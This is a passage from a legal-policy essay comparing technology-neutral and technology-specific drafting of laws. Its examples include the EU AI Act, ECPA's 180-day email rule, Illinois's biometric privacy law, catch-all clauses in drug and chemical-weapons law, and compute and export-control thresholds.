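The European Union made the amendment in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, nine days before most of the Act was due to apply. The same regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The postponement was a political decision that no choice of words could have prevented.

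### Whether neutrality made the Act last

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and presented it as technology-neutral and future-proof. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use, so a system for marking exams would carry the duties attached to education. This assumed that each system's maker could state its purpose in advance. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the large language models behind such products can mark exams, write software and summarise police files, even though their makers did not design them specifically for any of these tasks.

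Legislators then considered separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy objected that a tiered scheme for such models would violate the Act's neutrality, because the Act was supposed to regulate applications, not the technology itself. Industry groups made a similar objection. The final Act nevertheless includes duties for all makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

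Neutrality had mixed effects on the Act's durability. The broad definition helped because it leaves room for new techniques. But strict neutrality would have excluded general-purpose models, and the Act would have been badly out of date when it came into force in August 2024. The chapter that covers these models is technology-specific, and it widened the Act's coverage. Whether a provision widens or narrows the law's coverage seems to matter more for durability than whether it is neutral.

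The Act also shows that general wording gives power to those who fill in the details. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, are broad enough to apply to many techniques. Engineers need more specific instructions, and the Act leaves much of the work of writing them to European standards bodies in which industry is prominent. These bodies can update a standard without a new law, which helps the Act last, but they may also settle questions about rights that voters would expect a parliament to decide.

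### The Copyright Act of 1976

The US Copyright Act, written half a century ago, protects works in "any tangible medium of expression, now known or later developed", and the congressional report on it referred to devices "not yet in use or even invented". This wording worked very well in one respect, because Congress did not need to amend the Act to protect a novel saved on a memory stick.

The Act also gives authors separate rights over copying, distributing and publicly performing their work. In 1976 these were mostly separate activities. One company pressed records in a factory and another broadcast songs from a transmitter. On the internet, a single transmission can both perform a song for the listener and deliver a copy that stays on the listener's computer. Linford calls the Act's reliance on older machines a "technological mindset". Birnhack, in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy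 Law*, finds more generally that laws that name no technology often still assume a particular one, and that this assumption becomes visible only when a new technology arrives.

Before signing, a drafter can check whether any of the wording suggests an older method. "Track", for example, suggests following a person from place to place. A model that uses old purchase records to work out where a person probably slept last Tuesday does not follow anybody, so an agency could say that it is not tracking. "Determine or infer a person's location, past or present" is less tied to the idea of following someone.

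Greenberg has four objections to the Act's neutrality, which Linford summarises as prediction, penumbra, perspective and pretence. Congress can imagine improvements to existing machines but not new kinds of machine, so it cannot predict whether applying old rights to them will serve the purpose of copyright. General words have a wide penumbra of doubtful cases, and litigants may spend years arguing over them because legislators assume that a neutral text needs no updating. Judges differ in perspective, since some look at how a machine works and others at what it produces. Neutrality may also be a pretence, because applying old rights to new businesses protects established ones.

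The objection about perspective applies most directly to use restrictions, which depend on people interpreting functional words by what a technology does. Although Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let users download music without paying, courts held them liable on different legal grounds, partly because their designs differed. Anyone planning a fourth service would have found the law hard to predict. But courts found grounds for liability each time, so the cases are better evidence that the law was uncertain than that it stopped covering new services.

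Greenberg would tie authors' rights to listed categories of technology and anything "substantively equivalent", and an administrative agency would decide what is equivalent. The maker of a new technology outside every category would usually pay a fee that the agency sets. Linford replies that this replaces one uncertain boundary with many, and may write old assumptions about technology even more firmly into the law. He also denies that neutrality is a pretence, since Congress deliberately extended copyright to later inventions.

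### One lookup and ten million

Neutral wording also has a weakness that matters especially for AI. Most functional verbs, such as "search", "review" and "look up", describe a single act, so a rule built on one of them usually doesn't specify how many times people may do it or what resources each time takes.

Suppose a contract allows officers to look up a person in a purchased database for any official purpose. A lookup by hand takes ten minutes, so an officer can do 48 in an eight-hour day. Ten million lookups would occupy 833 officers for a year of 250 working days. A program that does 100 a second would finish them in under 28 hours. The clause permits ten million lookups on the same terms as one, because the drafter didn't specify how lookups must be done, and doing them by hand had kept the number low.

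Forbidding lookups altogether would stop the program, but it would also stop an officer from checking a missing person's last address. Few agencies would sign such a ban, and few suppliers would want them to. The usual compromise is to permit ordinary lookups, which then allows any number of them.

Canada's Supreme Court has even treated disregard for scale as part of what neutrality requires. In *SOCAN v. Bell* (2012), the Court had to decide whether letting customers of online music shops listen to short samples of songs was "fair dealing", a use that needs no permission. One factor is how much of the work people use. Craig (2016) explains in *Technological Neutrality* that the Court looked at the amount in each sample rather than the total number of samples streamed, because counting the total would put digital uses at a disadvantage.

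That was a reasonable way to protect customers who wanted to hear a song before buying it. In a surveillance dispute, the same reasoning would lead a tribunal to examine each of the ten million lookups separately and find each one trivial. Courts don't have to apply that reasoning to surveillance. In *Reporters Committee*, a case about the FBI's rap sheets, the US Supreme Court treated a compiled file as quite different from the scattered records that went into it.

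Craig prefers a broader kind of neutrality, in which judges adjust rights as technology changes so that the law continues to serve its purposes. She compares this with Kerr's equilibrium-adjustment. A judge who took this approach could count the lookups. But the result would depend on that judge's view of the clause's purpose, so the parties could not rely on the wording alone.

Ignoring scale is harmless, and often useful, when a single act is bad enough to forbid. The EU's ban on fake intimate images applies to the first picture, and a minimum number would not improve it. In *Chatrie*, the US Supreme Court protected even a couple of hours of location data because it refused to make protection depend on quantity. Ignoring scale is a weakness when conduct is acceptable once but dangerous in bulk, as much surveillance is. Paul Ohm has argued for technology-specific surveillance laws partly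 because they make legislators return to the subject.

### Neutral rules that name scale or effect

A defender of neutrality can reply that neutral wording still allows limits on scale. A clause can limit a number or a consequence without mentioning AI, as the last two versions of the lookup clause below do.

| The officer may look up a person for an official purpose ... | One lookup by hand | Ten million by program | What the parties may dispute |
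|---|---|---|---|
| with no further condition | Allowed | Allowed | What counts as an official purpose |
| "but the Agency may look up no more than 20,000 persons a year" | Allowed | Forbidden if they concern more than 20,000 people | Whether a query that scans everybody and returns 50 names counts as 50 |
| "but not so as to reveal the associations of a large part of the public" | Allowed | Probably forbidden | How large a part, and what reveals an association |

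The reply shows that neutral wording can account for scale, but both solutions have drawbacks. The numerical limit is easy for an officer to follow once the parties have agreed how to count. It is also easy to evade, since three agencies with separate contracts could look up 60,000 people between them and pool the results. A limit of 20,000 may also be far too low in a year with a major terrorist attack, when it would stop searches that most people want.

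The wording about effects is harder to evade. If it applies to the agencies jointly, they cannot avoid it by splitting the work. It also covers a model that reveals people's associations without looking anyone up. But an officer cannot easily tell in advance when a programme will breach the clause, so a great deal depends on who interprets it. The word "untargeted" in the EU's ban on scraping presents a similar difficulty. It distinguishes collecting one suspect's photographs from collecting everyone's without setting a number, but someone still has to decide whether a list of two million names is a target.

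*Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) compares rules that require a certain component with rules that require only a certain result. Companies can easily follow the first kind, but the second can leave them unsure which technology would comply, and this hurts small companies most. Some regulators therefore add examples of technologies that comply. The parties to an AI contract could likewise add examples of uses, agreeing for instance that checking a missing person's address is allowed and that ranking a city's residents by how often they attend protests is not. The examples would become outdated, but the general wording would still apply to everything else.

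Koops similarly recommends mixing abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically. The right mixture depends partly on how turbulent the technology is and how urgently people need certainty. AI changes fast, which favours general wording, but an official who has to approve a programme this week needs wording specific enough to show whether it is lawful.

Limits on scale and effect also need somebody to measure what the agency does. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers may be able to count the queries. If the agency runs the model on its own classified network, only the agency has the logs, so the supplier cannot tell 20,000 lookups from ten million unless the contract requires the agency to keep a count and let an outsider check it.

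## Technology-specific wording and lists with a catch-all

A city that wants safe parks can forbid AK-47s, guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt somebody. Crootof and Ard use this series in *Structuring Techlaw* to show that wording can be more or less technology-specific, depending on how closely it describes a particular technical means. Technology-specific wording can still be vague about what people must do. A town in New York, for example, requires people with leaf blowers to take "reasonable steps" to limit their impact, which leaves the proper use of the machine to judgment.

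People can usually tell whether a specific rule applies to them, which matters most when breaking it could send them to prison. Specific wording also stops officials from applying a rule more broadly later, and governments often word weapons treaties narrowly for that reason. However, a specific rule may miss new tools, and it can also cover too much. Crootof and Ard cite a New York statute that requires public elevators to have a seat for the operator, though few elevators still have operators.

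### Ohm's argument for naming the technology

Paul Ohm gives the best defence of specific drafting, using surveillance laws as his case. Legislators who regulate a new surveillance tool know little about how the police will use it, and even less about the tool that will replace it. If they get a statute wrong, they do more harm than a judge who gets a case wrong, because the statute applies more broadly and is harder to revise. It may be better if a law written with so little knowledge doesn't last long. Legislators could give it an expiry date, but they would have to guess the date. Ohm points out that a law about telephones stops applying when people move to the internet, which is about when its assumptions stop being true. Legislators then have to consider the new tool and decide again.

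Most of this is plausible, but the last step is a prediction about legislators, and the record of Congress only partly supports it. The Wiretap Act of 1968 fits Ohm's argument fairly well. It protected conversations against "aural acquisition", meaning listening, so copying an email in transit did not violate it. Congress extended protection to electronic messages 18 years later, in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA).

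The same Act required investigators to get a court order before using a pen register, a device that records the numbers a phone dials, but it defined the device as one attached to a telephone line. In 1995 a federal court in California concluded that investigators needed no order under the statute to use a machine that picked up mobile phone signals from the air, because the machine was not attached to a line. A later machine, the cell-site simulator or "Stingray", imitates a phone company's tower. Phones look for a tower about every seven seconds (Izant 2016), and a phone that connects to the simulator transmits its identifying number.

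Congress revised the law on pen registers in 1994 and 2001 but wrote no rules specifically for these simulators. The 2001 revision removed the reference to a line. Federal investigators then used simulators under pen register orders, which a judge must grant if the government certifies that the information is relevant. Some states passed laws that name simulators. In Illinois, according to the Cato Institute, police must show a court probable cause before using one.

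### The 180-day rule

ECPA also contains the best-known example of specific wording that came to cover less. In 1986, people dialled up a server and downloaded their messages to their computers. Kerr (2013), in *The Next Generation Privacy Act*, points out that storage was expensive, so providers had little reason to keep messages for long. A message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. Congress therefore required a warrant for the contents of messages stored for 180 days or less, but let the government obtain older ones with a subpoena or a court order that is easier to get than a warrant.

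Storage then became so cheap that people stopped deleting their email. If someone has received messages at a steady rate for twelve years and kept them all, about 4% of them have the stronger protection. The other 96% have the weaker protection, even if the owner reads them every week. The phrase "one hundred and eighty days" failed because Congress used a message's age as evidence that its owner no longer cared about it, but wrote only the age into the law. If the exception had covered "abandoned" messages, a judge could have asked whether the owner had abandoned them.

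Hardly anyone now defends the 180-day rule. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for stored email, whatever its age, and the large providers began to insist on one. The Justice Department conceded in 2013 that the rule's distinction was outdated. In April 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for all stored content, but the bill stalled in the Senate over amendments its supporters would not accept (ZwillGen, 2017). According to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), members have introduced bills to update the most outdated parts of ECPA in every Congress for 15 years. The Act's drafters expected it to need updating after a decade, perhaps two. It is now 40 years old, and The Washington Stand reports on another bill to end the 180-day rule.

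This is a serious problem for Ohm's prediction. A unanimous vote in one chamber was not enough to amend the statute, partly because a bill that reopens an old law attracts people who want to change other parts of it.

### Who has a reason to ask for a new law

In the 1995 case, the gap helped the investigators, because they did not need an order where the statute did not apply. An agency that benefits from such a gap has no reason to ask Congress for a new law, and the people under surveillance may never find out that they need one. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, but a particular gap gets closed only if someone wants it closed enough to push for it.

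Ohm's newest proposal addresses this difficulty, whether or not he intended it to. It concerns "reverse searches", in which the government makes a company search its whole database for unknown people who were in a certain place or typed a certain phrase. As Brookings describes it, the proposal would ban reverse searches by default and then permit particular kinds, starting with geofence warrants under strict conditions. Because the ban is general and only the permissions are limited to specific techniques, the ban would cover any new kind of reverse search the police invented later. The police would then have to persuade Congress to permit it, and they have the means to make that request.

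Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, wants more technology-neutral rules in the same Act. He objects that investigators can collect data in real time with a pen register on a weaker showing than they need to obtain comparable data from storage. Specific rules tend to accumulate such differences because legislators write them at different times for different technologies. AI services add another difficulty because ECPA sorts providers into "electronic communication" services and "remote computing" services. Pervaiz (2026), in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*, examines how these categories apply to services that use AI. A conversation with a chatbot looks like a communication to the user, but it could also be a request to process data.

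### The autodialer

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) on the definition of a machine. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system", which it defines as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. Noah Duguid had no Facebook account but kept receiving texts from the company about logins to one. Facebook's system had his number in a database and texted it automatically, but didn't use a number generator.

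Duguid argued that the phrase about the generator applied only to "produce", so a system that only stored and dialled numbers would count. The Court applied the phrase to both "store" and "produce", partly because of the comma before it, and ruled for Facebook. Duguid also warned that number generators were a "senescent technology" that would soon be out of date. The Court answered that even if he was right, it could not rewrite the Act to update it.

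The Court had a good reason to avoid Duguid's reading. The definition depends on what the equipment has the capacity to do, whether or not the caller does it. Nearly every mobile phone can store and dial numbers, so his reading would have made nearly all of them autodialers. The broad reading covered too much because of the word "capacity", and the narrow reading missed companies that text from a stored list because of the word "generator". A definition based on the act, such as sending a sales message to more than 500 people without a person dialling each number, would have left ordinary phone users alone and still covered bulk marketing from a database.

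Another phrase in the same Act, which separately restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", has lasted much better. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. The next month the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the Act. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, trial judges no longer have to follow the commission's reading, but it fits the ordinary meaning of the word. "Artificial voice" describes what a person hears on answering the phone, while "number generator" describes a part inside the caller's equipment, which the caller can replace without changing anything for the person called.

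### Illinois's biometric law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and people worried about who would buy its database. The Act requires a private company to give notice and get a written release before it collects a person's "biometric identifier". The definition is a closed list of retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. The Act also covers identifying information based on any of these, "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared". People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

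Clearview AI built a facial-recognition service by scraping billions of images from platforms such as Facebook, on a scale that few people in 2008 would have thought possible. A lawsuit under the Illinois Act and other states' privacy laws ended in a settlement worth about $50 million, as Curl and Rozenshtein report. The settlement did not decide what the Act means, but federal judges in Illinois had already rejected the most promising defence in 2017. Companies had argued that because the Act excludes "photographs", it also excludes scans made from photographs. The judges reasoned that a scan of face geometry is the same whether the company measures a face or a picture of one.

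The word "voiceprint" has also applied to newer products, without the legislature having to mention language models. In 2022 a federal judge let a customer sue McDonald's over an AI system that took drive-through orders, because the customer had plausibly alleged that it measured voices in a way that could identify people. In December 2025 an Illinois resident sued Fireflies.AI, whose assistant transcribes meetings and tells the speakers apart.

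The Act has gaps too. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that it did not cover "face signatures" Facebook had made of people without accounts, because the signatures could not be used to identify anyone. A system that recognises people by the way they walk uses nothing on the Act's list. The Act also does not apply to state or local government agencies, so it would not stop a police department from searching Clearview's database. US police had run nearly a million such searches by 2023.

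Legislators did return to this law quickly, because the companies bound by it wanted a change and had the money and lobbyists to ask for one. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company breaks the Act every time it scans the same person, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that its employees' fingerprint scans could cost it more than $17 billion. Eighteen months later, Illinois limited each person to one recovery of damages.

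The Illinois Act is technology-specific in places, but most of its list names parts of the body. Faces and voices will still identify people when today's software is obsolete. By contrast, a threshold of 180 days on a server made sense only while storage was expensive. Schuett suggests that AI rules could refer to technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physical interaction with the world. An approach seems the riskiest of these to name in a prohibition, because engineers may replace it for reasons unrelated to the law. Naming what the restriction protects is usually safer.

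### Adding a catch-all

To cover a gap such as the one for walking styles, a drafter can keep the list as a set of clear examples and add a catch-all clause, a general prohibition that covers unlisted equivalents. Washington State did this in its 2017 biometric law. Its definition lists fingerprints, voiceprints and eyes, then adds other "unique biological patterns or characteristics" used to identify a person, which should include a walk. But the same definition excludes photographs, video and audio recordings "or data generated therefrom". Because most facial recognition starts with a photograph, this exclusion removes more from the law's coverage than the catch-all adds.

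Courts may also read a catch-all narrowly. A 1919 federal law on stolen vehicles covered automobiles, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the defendant had arranged for a stolen aeroplane to be flown from Illinois to Oklahoma. An aeroplane fits that wording, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because "vehicle" in everyday speech suggests something that moves on land, as everything on the list did. Lawyers call reading general words in the light of the list *ejusdem generis*, "of the same kind". Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945. A drafter can reduce the risk of a narrow reading by stating what the listed items have in common, for example "or any other means of identifying a person who has not agreed to it".

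The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, puts its general prohibition before its lists of named chemicals. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. The three lists, called schedules, only determine what governments must declare and inspectors must check, so a chemical that isn't on them can still be illegal as a weapon.

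This arrangement works well when someone uses a chemical that is not on the schedules. Chlorine is used to purify drinking water and has never been on them, but it was a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped it on towns. The Novichok nerve agent used to poison people in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on them either, but the attack was still prohibited. Governments agreed in 2019 to add the Novichok family so that inspectors could monitor it. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that an AI model for drug discovery, set to look for toxicity, had proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours. Some were known nerve agents and many were new. The prohibition would apply to anyone who made one of the new molecules for use as a poison, even if it had not been added to a schedule.

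The purpose test has weaknesses too. A government's intention is hard to prove, though the condition on quantities helps, since few laboratories could justify having a tonne of nerve agent. Inspectors also give unlisted chemicals less attention. The permitted purposes include law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. The Convention's members did not decide until 2021 that using such aerosols is inconsistent with the law-enforcement exception.

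### "Substantially similar" drugs and vagueness

American drug law starts from a list, and for years chemists could escape it by slightly altering a listed molecule. The Federal Analogue Act of 1986 was meant to stop them by treating some unlisted substances intended for human consumption as listed drugs. Most courts read the Act as setting two requirements. The substance's chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest schedules. The substance must also have a substantially similar or greater effect on the central nervous system, or the defendant must have claimed or intended that it would.

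In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld a conviction for distributing 1,4-butanediol, an industrial solvent. The solvent is structurally similar to GHB, a listed sedative, and the body converts it into GHB. The case was fairly easy because the solvent met both tests, for structure and for effect. Structure alone can be much harder to judge, since chemists have no agreed measure of how similar two molecules must be to count as "substantially" similar.

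The vagueness objection rests on an American constitutional rule that a criminal statute is void if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado accepted the objection for a drug called AET, after experts disagreed about its structure, but most courts have rejected it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which concerned a man who sold "bath salts", the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew that the law controlled the substance or knew the features that make it an analogue. The Court said that this requirement eases concerns about vagueness. It protects people who have no idea what they are selling, but gives less help to a chemist who knows a molecule's structure and still cannot predict whether a jury will find it similar.

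Eight days later, in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a different catch-all, in the Armed Career Criminal Act. That Act imposed longer sentences for repeated violent felonies. It listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury. Under the Court's earlier decisions, a judge had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine the ordinary version of the crime, and estimate how dangerous that was. The Court found this hopelessly uncertain, especially since the listed crimes differ so much in how they cause injury. A jury applying the Analogue Act has an easier task, because it compares a real substance with a particular drug on the list.

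Even a valid catch-all can be laborious to enforce. Prosecutors may have to bring in chemists to establish similarity again in each trial, so the government has continued to add drugs to the list. In 2018 it listed fentanyl-related substances as a class, defined by specified changes to the fentanyl molecule, and Congress made this permanent in 2025. A chemist can check whether a substance fits this definition without guessing. But the definition depends only on structure, so it also includes molecules that might turn out to be harmless, or even useful as medicines.

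The vagueness doctrine applies mainly to criminal statutes, so a supplier and an agency can agree to a looser catch-all than Congress could safely enact. They still have to settle who decides which uses are similar. If a contract forbids facial recognition "or any substantially similar use", and the agency decides what is similar, the ban will probably cover little beyond facial recognition.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

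The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal statute signed in May 2025, has both a list and a catch-all. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images when a victim notifies them. The Act also covers fakes, which it calls "digital forgeries" and defines as intimate visual depictions created through "software, machine learning, artificial intelligence, or any other computer-generated or technological means". The depiction must also be indistinguishable from an authentic one to a reasonable person who views it as a whole.

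The table applies the criminal provision to five fakes, all intimate, made without consent and harmful to the person shown.

| The fake | Probable result | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic image from a future generator that uses no machine learning, posted online | Covered | "any other ... technological means" |
| A realistic image with "made with AI" printed across it, posted online | Open to argument | "indistinguishable", "as a whole" |
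| A recognisable cartoon, posted online | Not covered | "indistinguishable" |
| A cloned voice in a sexual recording, posted online | Not covered | "visual depiction" |
| A realistic image that its maker shows to nobody | Not covered | "publish" |

The Act names AI, but this doesn't narrow its scope, because the catch-all covers almost any other way of making a picture. Better image generators should increase its coverage, since more of their output will pass for real. The Act's description of the result is narrower. A publisher can add a label in seconds and argue that no reasonable viewer would mistake the image for a photograph, though the label does little for the person shown. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which gives people rights over the use of their voices, avoids this problem. It protects a sound that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person, whether the voice is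 real or simulated, and doesn't require that anyone be deceived.

Congress could have used the same approach and covered any intimate image in which people would recognise the victim. That would include the labelled image and the cartoon, but also some satire, and American courts are wary of laws that restrict satire. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal judges have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws might discourage parody. Removing "indistinguishable" would therefore make the Act cover more of the harm, but could also make it easier to challenge in court.

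## Rules triggered by a measured level of capability

Some legislators and regulators want a law to cover more as technology improves, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act should. They write capability-indexed rules, which apply or not depending on what an AI system, or technology generally, can do. An open test of feasibility also depends on capability, but somebody has to judge each case to know whether the rule applies, while a numerical threshold lets people find out by measuring.

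| Form of index | Example of a trigger | What happens to coverage as technology advances |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | More than 10^25 operations of training | It grows as developers use more computation, but efficient training lets equally capable models stay below the line |
| Relative threshold | Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | The number of models covered stays roughly level, and older models drop out although they can do as much as before |
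| Test score | At least 50% on a named test | It grows until nearly every new model passes, after which the score no longer separates them |
| Price per task | Less than $50 to review one person's records | It grows as prices fall |

Each of these numbers is a proxy for harm, so a rule based on one can miss an increase in harm that does not raise the number.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold triggers a rule when the number of arithmetic operations used to train a language model reaches a set level. The developer knows this number before anyone has tested the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) says regulators liked these thresholds partly because larger training runs had fairly predictably produced more capable models. Only a few rich companies could afford such runs, so a threshold also spared everyone else the burden of regulation.

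Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data count towards the total along with the main training run. The European Commission can also put a model below this threshold in the same category. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the compute figure as the most concrete of several ways to identify such models.

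The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, although it presumes them from an absolute figure. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 but is well behind the leaders can therefore argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also amend the figure without a new law, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act gives no formula for doing so. The paper mentions a recommendation to raise the figure to 10^26, but it was still 10^25 in April 2026.

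California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the act now covers the same models as California's law. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York officials cannot change the compute threshold themselves, but from 2028 they must report to the legislature every year and may recommend updates.

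These laws regulate developers and place few limits on what customers may do. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to publish any general restrictions on the use of a new frontier model, but lets the developer decide what they are. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The Act would therefore not cover an agency that used a model to review 20 million people, however much computation the developer had used to train the model.

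### How many models will cross the lines

By July 2024, developers had officially reported that one model available in the EU exceeded 10^25 operations, and outside estimates added a handful more. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 165 models above 10^25 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% range 45 to 148) by the end of 2028.

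The forecast behind these figures assumes that the total computation used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. It estimates how much of that computation will go to training models for release, then divides that amount among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The forecast counts models rather than legal obligations, so it includes some models that will never be on sale in Europe or the United States and leaves out duties that companies may have when they modify somebody else's model.

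A relative threshold, by contrast, depends on how a model's training computation compares with that of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. A small regulator could handle that number more easily, but falling outside the range doesn't show that a model is safe. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in 17 to 20 months. At that rate, a model that set the record would drop out of the range in under two years, even though its abilities had not changed.

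Whether 165 models is too many depends on the purpose of the threshold. If legislators want warning of dangers nobody has seen before, they need to watch the leading models, and a fixed threshold will burden many companies for little benefit. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, the hundredth model with that ability deserves as much attention as the first. Likewise, an agency can profile people with last year's model, so a restriction on surveillance that covered only the leading systems would work poorly.

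### Capable models below the line

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. Suppose the amount falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, which is under the American line, and about 7 × 10^24 in three years, which is under the European line as well. More of the largest models would be covered over the same period, so a regulator who only counted the models above the line would not notice that models of today's ability were no longer covered.

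Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. The New York State Senate's original bill expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended law has no such clause. It counts a developer's modifications to an existing model, and a new model trained on another model's answers may not qualify as a modification. In Europe, the computation used to generate the answers probably counts toward the small model's training total because it produces synthetic data, but it may be a small fraction of the computation used to train the large model.

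Other improvements come after training. A "reasoning" model gives better answers if it works on a problem for longer, and a customer can also run it a thousand times and keep the best result. Two customers can therefore get very different capabilities from the same model, depending on how much they spend. Caputo argues that Article 51 may miss this, since it counts only computation used for training. He wrote when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest training runs, and others disputed whether larger runs were near the limit of what they could achieve. His legal argument holds either way, but it applies to only part of the shift to reasoning models. New York's law expressly counts the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, and the European definition seems broad enough to include it, but neither counts the computation that customers pay for later.

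Enforcement is weak even for computation that counts towards a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no law provides an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a more optimistic view of thresholds. It describes them as always imperfect, but argues that anyone is unlikely ever to train a very powerful model on thousands of home computers. Regulators can therefore concentrate on data centres, which are hard to hide.

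### Export controls since the 1990s

American export-control officials have much longer experience of keeping a numerical limit up to date. In the 1990s, a company needed a licence to sell a computer to China or Russia if its performance exceeded a limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In January 1996 the limit was 2,000 for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. In August 2000 it became 28,000 for both. It had reached 85,000 by January 2002, when officials raised it to 190,000. *Export Controls* (2002), by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, reported seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase in the limit.

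The limit applied to each computer individually. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had linked ordinary computers, not subject to export controls, into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. GAO called the system ineffective, and the experts it consulted considered MTOPS an outdated measure. The limit may still have had some value, because running a cluster was harder than building one.

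The evidence for raising the limit was also weak. The government justified the 2002 increase by predicting that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. When GAO contacted the ten companies that the government had named as makers, only Unisys was producing one. The prediction had come from industry representatives, who wanted to sell to China. The Commerce Department replied that its review had been thorough, and the State Department argued that clusters had already made the limit unenforceable. According to BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), an international revision of the control list in December 2002 adopted the same figure of 190,000.

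In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of AI chips to China, based partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to its restricted chips but had less bandwidth. A year later, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS dropped the criterion that Nvidia had designed around and relied on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of operations per second. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence at 4,800 TPP, or at 1,600 if it had enough performance per square millimetre. The second condition covered efficient new chips without covering old ones of similar speed.

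*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that the new definition worked, since buyers switched from legal workarounds to smuggling. Smuggling can be prosecuted, whereas buying Nvidia's redesigned chips had been legal.

A threshold can also change for reasons unrelated to technology. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to export to China chips that were below 21,000 TPP and met other conditions. President Trump had said he would allow such sales in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

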